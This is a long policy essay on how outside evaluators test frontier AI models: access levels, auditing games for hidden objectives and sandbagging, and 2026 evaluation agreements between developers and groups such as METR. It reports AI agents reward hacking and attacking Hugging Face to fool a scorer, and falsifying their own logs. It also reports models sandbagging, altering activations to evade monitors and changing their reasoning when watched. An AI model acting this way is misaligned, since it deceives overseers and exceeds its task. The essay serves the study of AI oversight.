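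The claim is wrong about China, and since August 2026 it has also been wrong about the law in the EU. The European Commission has a stronger legal right to access frontier models than any other Western government, but it apparently hasn't used that right yet. The EU now needs a secure place to run tests, more people to run them, and a decision to demand a model from a company that would rather negotiate. Even then, its power will be weakest before a model is released, when a bad test result would be most useful.

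## How much access does a valid outside test need?

The European Commission can demand anything from a connection to a model to a copy of its weights, but nobody has settled which of these a good test needs. Critics of developer-run testing assume that outsiders need deep access to produce the decisive evidence. Google took the opposite view in 2021, telling the EU that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than reading its source code, such as examining its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) called this claim unsubstantiated.

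Each side is right about some tests. To find out whether a model can write a working cyberattack, a tester only has to get it to write one. But the model's answers may not help a tester much in finding out whether it has a hidden goal, or what it did on the company's servers last month.

### What each kind of access adds

A tester who sees only a model's outputs can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but proving that none exists is much harder because nobody can try every possible input. The tester also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. Even so, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends output-only access as the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system and works regardless of how that system is built.

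Testing is more efficient when testers can see how likely the model was to choose each word. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of missing it. With word probabilities, the tester can calculate the probability of that answer directly, provided they know what wording to look for.

Access to a model's chain of thought, or to a helpful-only version of the model, helps a tester tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. Comparing the helpful-only version with the public one also shows how much the safeguards achieve.

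Fine-tuning, or further training on examples the tester supplies, can uncover abilities that no prompt brings out. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, which someone who stole the model's weights could also do.

With white-box access, a tester can use gradients, which measure how a small change to an input would affect the output. Using gradients, a computer can search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards much faster than by trial and error. The tester can also look for information in the model's activations. Suppose a tester worries that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Asking the model questions could reveal examples of this. But Casper and colleagues argue that if nobody could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal,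 the tester would have much stronger evidence that the model doesn't do it.

Evaluators with access to the training data can check what dangerous knowledge a model might have learned and whether the data included the test questions. Outside researchers examining widely used datasets have found child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked.

Logs of internal use provide a different kind of evidence because they record what a model did. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in relied on OpenAI's records and couldn't query the main model involved.

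### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy combines these possibilities into three levels of access. These levels describe what a tester receives, while the four assurance levels for audits describe how much confidence a reader can have in the findings.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, chain of thought, earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | Outline of the training data, system prompt, tools, safeguards, and the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
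| AL2 | Also word probabilities, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | Also detailed testing methods and settings | At least 20 business days | Large improvements in ability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the result |

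Charnock and colleagues designed the levels to clarify the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They think developers can clearly provide AL2. In January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, but Goodfire has since agreed to analyse OpenAI's models during training.

Even AL1 gives far more access than a customer gets, so a developer's offer of "black-box access" may mean almost nothing or most of what a capability test needs. Researchers also draw the boundaries differently, with Charnock and colleagues counting ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access and Casper and colleagues counting it as white-box.

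The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own list of needs before February 2025. It wanted the version of the model that the developer planned to release, a helpful-only version, and the ability to fine-tune the model and turn safeguards on and off. It also asked for regular discussions with the staff who knew the model best, the developer's test results, enough time, and guarantees that the developer wouldn't log AISI's tests.

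Weights and activations were not on this list. AISI was mainly measuring dangerous abilities, and good advice from the developer's staff may help more with that than access to the model's internals. AISI was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model to gain time, but admitted that nobody knew how to define "similar". Its later results for Claude Mythos Preview show the danger of relying on an earlier model, since a newer checkpoint succeeded twice as often on the same simulated network.

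### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to hide this when asked. They then ran an "auditing game" to test whether four teams could discover the hidden objective.

Three teams found the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that the team limited to the model's public interface failed, while access to the weights and training data led to success. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, lists the main methods for this kind of audit. Auditors can search the training data for the source of a suspicious behaviour. They can get the model to write as someone other than the assistant, which may make it less secretive. They can also use sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations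 into features a person can interpret.

The game is good evidence that access can matter, but it involved one model and four teams. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed. This matters because a developer might be much more willing to let an auditor search its training data on its premises than to hand over the weights.

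A second game was more discouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave investigators five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are small classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. After another 80 hours, during which they could also train the models, they got two right.

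The probes did better than black-box methods, but harmless quirks in the honest models set off false alarms. Fine-tuning helped most. A single correct example of the task was enough to restore the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding something. Fine-tuning may still be enough for a dangerous-capability test, which only needs to measure what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues caution that performance may be harder to restore in models that underperform for reasons of their own than in theirs, which were trained to underperform.

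The best evidence against requiring white-box access comes from AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. They used two methods to instil the behaviours and two to discourage confession, which produced 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model with 13 different sets of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

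The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. Its best tool, which used a second AI model to write many fragments of text for the target to complete, raised this to 58%. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but the agent did slightly worse with them on the hardest. One white-box tool, which altered a model's activations to make it more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the models began to report faults they didn't have.

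These results show that a tester can have deep access and still do badly, but they also depend on the investigator's skill. When the agent had text completion but no help from the second model, it left the tool unused in two-thirds of its attempts. A human expert, or a better agent, might learn much more from the internals.

AuditBench also does not support limiting testers to a chat window. The three best tools were technically black-box, but they required the tester to control the format of the conversation or write the start of the model's reply. On the models that best resisted investigation, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

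### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor who can't get more access could make up for it with more queries or more computing power. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the audit. They varied access by changing how much of the model's internal processing the probe could see, starting with the final answer and moving inward layer by layer. They varied data by changing the number of queries, and computing power by changing the size of the probe.

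They trained probes 64 times for each combination of the three resources, then drew curves joining the combinations that produced equally good audits. If a curve connects a point with a lot of access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, an auditor with less access can reach the same accuracy by using more queries.

The team did this for three tasks. In the first, the probe estimated a classifier's "fairness gap", the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people:

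gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The third task was to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie. For both tasks, the score is the chance that the probe scores a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

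| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Queries | 4 to 100 for each estimate | 1 to 1,400 for each model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Score rises from 0.50 by about 0.19 in total | First visible layer adds 0.13; each later one adds 0.01 or less |
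| Effect of more data | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | Adds 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |
| Effect of more computing power | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, except for the smallest probes | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages computed from the model's outputs. An auditor can estimate those averages better by collecting more outputs, and seeing inside the model adds little.

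Detecting manipulation, however, can require more than the model's answers. Suppose an auditor asks how a model would treat one loan applicant, and the developer returns its decision on a similar applicant. A plain "yes" or "no" contains no trace of the switch, so probes given only the answer did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power they had. They did better with access to the strength of the prediction and the internal layers, especially the layer nearest the input, which probably retained details of the applicant that later layers had lost.

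In detecting lies, more data could almost make up for less access. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internal layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and access to a single layer scored 0.92. A probe with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. How well data made up for access varied between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on Gemma might require too little access for testing Mistral.

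Charnock and colleagues had concluded that different kinds of access don't appear to be substitutes. Their example was a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which could be very hard to find with black-box access even if the tester had all the training data. The two positions are compatible, because more queries can compensate for less access when the outputs contain at least a faint sign of the problem, but even a thousand times as many won't help when the outputs contain none, as in the manipulation task.

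### From small models to frontier models

Lawmakers shouldn't write these numbers directly into law. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, and the researchers knew the right answers because they had built the models. The language models were larger, but most of their lies resulted from instructions to lie, and a probe may have learned to detect signs of those instructions.

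The results on other kinds of lie support this suspicion. With full access and the most data, probes scored an average of 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new types. Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing on lies in which a model changed its choice under pressure. More data or more access sometimes made the results on new types worse, perhaps because the probes became too specialised. An auditor of a frontier model would also have to detect new types of lie, since nobody can supply thousands of labelled examples of a type that no model has told yet.

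The curves also show the best of the 64 runs, so they overstate how well a typical run does, but a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. The experiments stopped at activations and didn't test access to weights, fine-tuning, training data or logs. Goyal and colleagues suggest that researchers could add some of these later. For now, the best support for giving investigators logs comes from real incidents.

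### Models that recognise a test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". The claim is reasonable for a simple hiring tool, which can't tell an auditor's application from a real one, but wrong for a language model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour.

Every kind of access has a weakness when a model can tell that it is being tested. More queries only give the tester more examples of how the model behaves under test. The chain of thought may show that the model suspects a test, but OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra changed its explanations when it recognised that someone was watching. A helpful-only version may reveal hidden abilities, but people won't use that version, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how the released model will behave.

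Activations could reveal a suspicion that the model doesn't write down. But researchers have to train a probe to recognize deception, usually with models they have instructed or trained to deceive. *AI Deception* also cites work in which researchers trained models to evade this kind of monitor by altering their activations.

Fine-tuning can restore abilities that a model is hiding, but it is much less useful for testing alignment, because training a model to behave well changes what the tester is trying to measure.

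Logs of real work are probably the best answer, because the model had less reason to suspect a test. But an agent may know that staff monitor it, and logs can't show how it would act in a situation it hasn't faced. An evaluator could use them to write more realistic tests, as OpenAI did when it had a new model respond to old conversations.

### What developers stand to lose

The worst outcome for a developer is theft of the model's weights, but most tests don't require the evaluator to have a copy. An evaluator can study activations or fine-tune the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

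Partial access can reveal more than it appears to. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and design. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be safe, but that sharing certain calculations involving the weights might let someone reconstruct them. Developers therefore need to assess each request individually, since the labels "grey-box" and "white-box" are a poor guide to the danger.

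A helpful-only model poses a more direct risk, because a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack without stealing anything. This risk exists even at the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels.

Trade secrets are a fair concern when evaluators ask to see training data or methods, especially if the same people work for several developers. But companies already take a similar risk with their own staff, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, developers regularly try to recruit one another's researchers, who may take more know-how with them than an auditor would. Goyal and colleagues add that people can extract training data from a model, or train a copy on its answers, through an ordinary public interface.

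User privacy is mainly a concern for logs of real conversations and training data that contains personal details, so a developer that cites privacy as a reason to limit access should say which records it means.

Giving evaluators access also takes staff time. Someone has to set it up, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

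### Testing without handing over the model

One compromise is a research interface that lets an outside evaluator run white-box tests remotely while the weights stay with the developer. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 was a limited example that let customers retrain the model without downloading it. Evaluators can run only the experiments the interface supports, and nobody had yet designed an interface that was secure and flexible enough for every serious test.

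Alternatively, the developer can give evaluators a mock model and mock data. The evaluators develop their tests on these and send the finished tests to run on the real system. This protects the real model well, but it suits a fixed set of questions better than an investigation. An evaluator who sees something odd in the results has to write and send another test, and the mock model may not have the flaw they need to explore.

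Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, on its devices. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. Developers could give visitors temporary accounts, escort them and ban wireless connections on outside equipment. On-site work allows the most flexible access, including to logs and staff, but only a few people can visit at a time. Because the developer controls the equipment, evaluators might also need a way to check that the model they are testing is the one in use.

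Secure enclaves, areas of a computer that protect data even while it is in use, could let each side keep its secrets during a remote test. Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still required everyone to be online at once, and that privacy tools needed to become more efficient for very large computations. Keeping a test confidential also doesn't make it a good test, because the developer still chooses which model and records to put in the enclave.

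Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise material too sensitive to show an outsider. They would also let part of an audit team read some documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI summary would protect personal details in millions of logs, but the auditor would have to trust the AI to pick out what mattered. METR's investigators had doubts about the AI agents that helped them with the Hugging Face records, so an auditor would at least need to compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

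Security and independence conflict most directly over who records what the evaluator does. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails, which help a developer detect theft, but AISI wants its tests to go unlogged. A developer could perhaps record file transfers and attempts to copy the model without storing the prompts, but it might then miss an evaluator using a helpful-only model to plan an attack.

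Casper and colleagues propose handling such conflicts by letting a developer object to a particular request on security grounds. Someone would then rule on the objection, but they don't say who should. If the developer decides, it can refuse the tests it fears most by calling them a security risk.

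## What outside evaluators were allowed to see and publish in 2026

No American law settles disagreements over what evaluators may see and publish, so developers and evaluators have settled them by contract. In October 2025 METR was commenting on one company's draft report, and a year later six of its staff had desks at Anthropic. Evaluators gained access faster than they gained the right to publish what they learned, and by the autumn of 2026 the two sides were arguing mainly about publication.

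### Checking Anthropic's own account

METR began by checking the reasoning in a developer's report on its own risks. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. It gave METR both the full draft and the redacted version meant for the public, and answered follow-up questions in writing and in conversation. According to METR (2025), the exchange led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR also found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

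That judgement is useful because an ordinary reader can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Readers still have to trust METR, but it has less reason than Anthropic to hide an embarrassing result.

METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in much the same way in March 2026. It reviewed both the public version, dated 11 February, and a then unpublished revision that Anthropic provided on 3 March. METR described in an appendix how the two reviews differed, and promised another if the published revision contained anything that changed its opinion. METR (2026) judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope, and tried to point out wherever its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see.

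METR was more critical in May. It thought Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, but METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the level of detail in the questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it, while a company still employed all its researchers.

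METR was therefore free to criticise Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, but its verdict covered only that model and weaker ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the verdict did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier. Mythos Preview was much stronger than Opus 4.6 and already in use.

### Four companies at once

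For the Frontier Risk Report, METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI instead of checking one written by a developer. The companies let METR see their internal models' raw chain of thought and told it how fast progress was. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR then wrote a private report for each company, asked each one which non-public details it could publish, and released a joint report in May.

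METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity: what harmful things the companies' agents were able to do, whether they might try, and whether they could succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that agents could not make a rogue deployment very hard to stop, but it did not expect this to last. It predicted that such deployments could become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

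The companies had no right to approve the joint report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

But METR accepted other limits. A company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR disclosed this only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several interesting supporting details were removed without any mention. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

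METR attributed these choices partly to its need for good relationships with the companies. It stood by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

The lack of comparisons between companies is probably the greatest loss to the public. A regulator or a large customer would want to know which company had the weakest monitoring, but the joint report was not meant to show this. Because companies could leave silently, outsiders also can't be sure that only four took part at the start.

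Publication rights then got worse again with METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR said this was because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. But the four companies had also shared sensitive information for the Frontier Risk Report, without getting the right to approve its publication.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR set out what an outside investigation of such an incident should cover. It wanted investigators to establish what the agents had done and why, then look for the root cause. They would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, and suggested that a narrower investigation could establish the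 basic facts sooner.

OpenAI agreed to a narrow investigation the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They had seven questions to answer:

- Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
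- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The other six closely resembled questions METR had proposed.

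The investigators expected to spend two days on site, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search could easily miss agents that had communicated with the attackers but done little themselves. OpenAI invited the team back on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments. After the team pointed out gaps in a second draft of its report, OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. Some of these were also in the earlier set, so the final total was about 1,300.

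The extra visits led to substantial revisions. For example, the investigators learned only on the last visit that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was an agent's name, and usually meant the agent organising much of the work. They had thought it referred to a stage of a project, and a report written after the planned two days might well have contained that mistake.

They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running a hacking benchmark that included some impossible tasks, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. That led to the attack, which seems to have been meant mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Agents took part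 even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

The agents put much of this effort into defeating a check that OpenAI had not set up. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached an answer.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of its own record. The investigators found only small tests of falsification, but they could not rule out larger falsifications, which would have been harder to detect. This weakens the case for relying on logs when a model might recognise that it is being tested, because a capable agent may be able to alter the logs too.

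### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't test how the model would have behaved in other circumstances. They had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. To check whether they had received enough data, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the run in which an agent had written it. They concluded that their data included the vast majority of the relevant activity. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

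The investigators found the data harder to read than to get. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Greenblatt later wrote that the output of the AI agents they relied on was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reported. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the incident, so the investigators were partly relying on a model to explain what other copies of it had done.

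OpenAI also set the dates under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. It had said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies, and whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else.

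The investigators also could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says it was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If he is right, the public has a detailed account of one of them and little idea how typical it was.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

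METR admitted that the investigators worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected how they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming. There is no sign that they reported anything false, but readers can't know what a team without this worry would have emphasised.

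### The September pledges

The break-in increased the pressure on developers to give outside evaluators longer access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the pace of model improvement, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators, with "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

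The public needs outside evaluators to have both access and editorial freedom, and a company can promise one without the other. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's access and confidentiality terms might see almost everything and help the company fix its problems, but couldn't tell anyone else about them.

In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord later that month did not specify how to carry out such evaluations.

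### The quarrel over publication

In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. On 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges, both companies were still asking for strict editorial control. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible, at least with some evaluators.

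The companies worried that embedded evaluators might take secrets to a rival. The measures discussed included having company staff watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The worry has some basis. In August, according to its *Updates*, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but an organisation with detailed knowledge of several developers is an obvious target.

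Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while building a relationship with them. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

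Anthropic's answer confirms part of the Reuters report, since the company kept the right to approve newcomers. OpenAI's answer depends on what counts as confidential. The information that companies value most often overlaps with the evidence of risk. For instance, details of how a company trained its model could interest a competitor and also help explain why the model cheats on tests.

OpenAI's description of its standard practice did not match all its contracts either. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks in the summer testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the evaluators have not verified this. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose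 what OpenAI had redacted.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but, "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost". METR's accounts of its May and August reports support her view, because both describe decisions it made to protect its relationships with developers.

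### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The announcement met much of what METR had called on developers to do a day earlier, which was to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access.

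Anthropic's employees may share information with the six METR evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six work apart from the rest of METR, and their material is closed even to METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This separation addresses much of the worry about leaks without limiting METR to one developer.

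METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic can't veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Only METR has these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions.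 Anthropic had named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator in September, but had not yet decided what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic compares the scheme to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank can't remove them, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to have it.

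### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each organisation has a different job and different terms.

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

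Apollo's rule on staff interviews is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This is reasonable because employees can be wrong about their own company. But asking for confirmation means telling OpenAI what Apollo heard, which could reveal who talked if the team is small. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

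METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can examine saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI said in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle to a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet settled its scope.

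Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

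Goodfire's work on models in training is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

The table compares the two companies' terms. A dash marks a term that public accounts of the agreement leave open.

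| Agreement | Scope | Length | Staff interviews | Payment | Redaction | Unreleased models | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | — | — | — | Anthropic must approve publication | — | Anthropic can withhold approval |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | — | — | — | Allowed, but no approval needed to publish | — | Evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
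| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | — | Staff can talk as they would to a colleague | None, under METR's policy | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Internal systems open; architecture withheld | METR can publicly challenge redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking to others | — | Confidential information, including evidence | Selected models and saved versions | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions and refusals |
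| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | — | — | None, under METR's policy | Confidential information | Saved versions from that run | — |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks | Researchers OpenAI has approved | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Intellectual property and other non-public information | At least one, but Transluce can't publish results about it | OpenAI contact, then executives, then a board committee |
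| OpenAI and Goodfire | Inner workings of models during training | — | — | — | Confidential information | Models in training | — |

The restriction on what Transluce can publish about unreleased models could matter most. If Transluce found that an internal-only model deceived people, it could not publish the result, but it would give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work independently of its executives. The committee could act on a warning, though the public would have to trust it to do so.

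### The dismissed researchers

In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

The researcher Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer when Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Another researcher, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators on the Hugging Face case. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

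These statements don't show whether the researchers broke a rule, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed them for sharing the same information in another context. A company is entitled to punish real leaks. But Mowshowitz points out that the dismissals could make the remaining staff afraid to talk to evaluators even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs over an outside safety collaboration will probably be careful about what they tell the next evaluators. Written permission to share information, such as Anthropic gave its staff, would reassure them more than a general promise of openness.

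### Whether the pilots keep Altman's promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also thought that OpenAI had offered less than it promised, as Korbak did. She told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the staff's Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Interviews matter, she said, because employees can tell investigators what they are missing. The Hugging Face investigation supports her point, since the investigators used conversations with staff to find out how OpenAI had put the data together.

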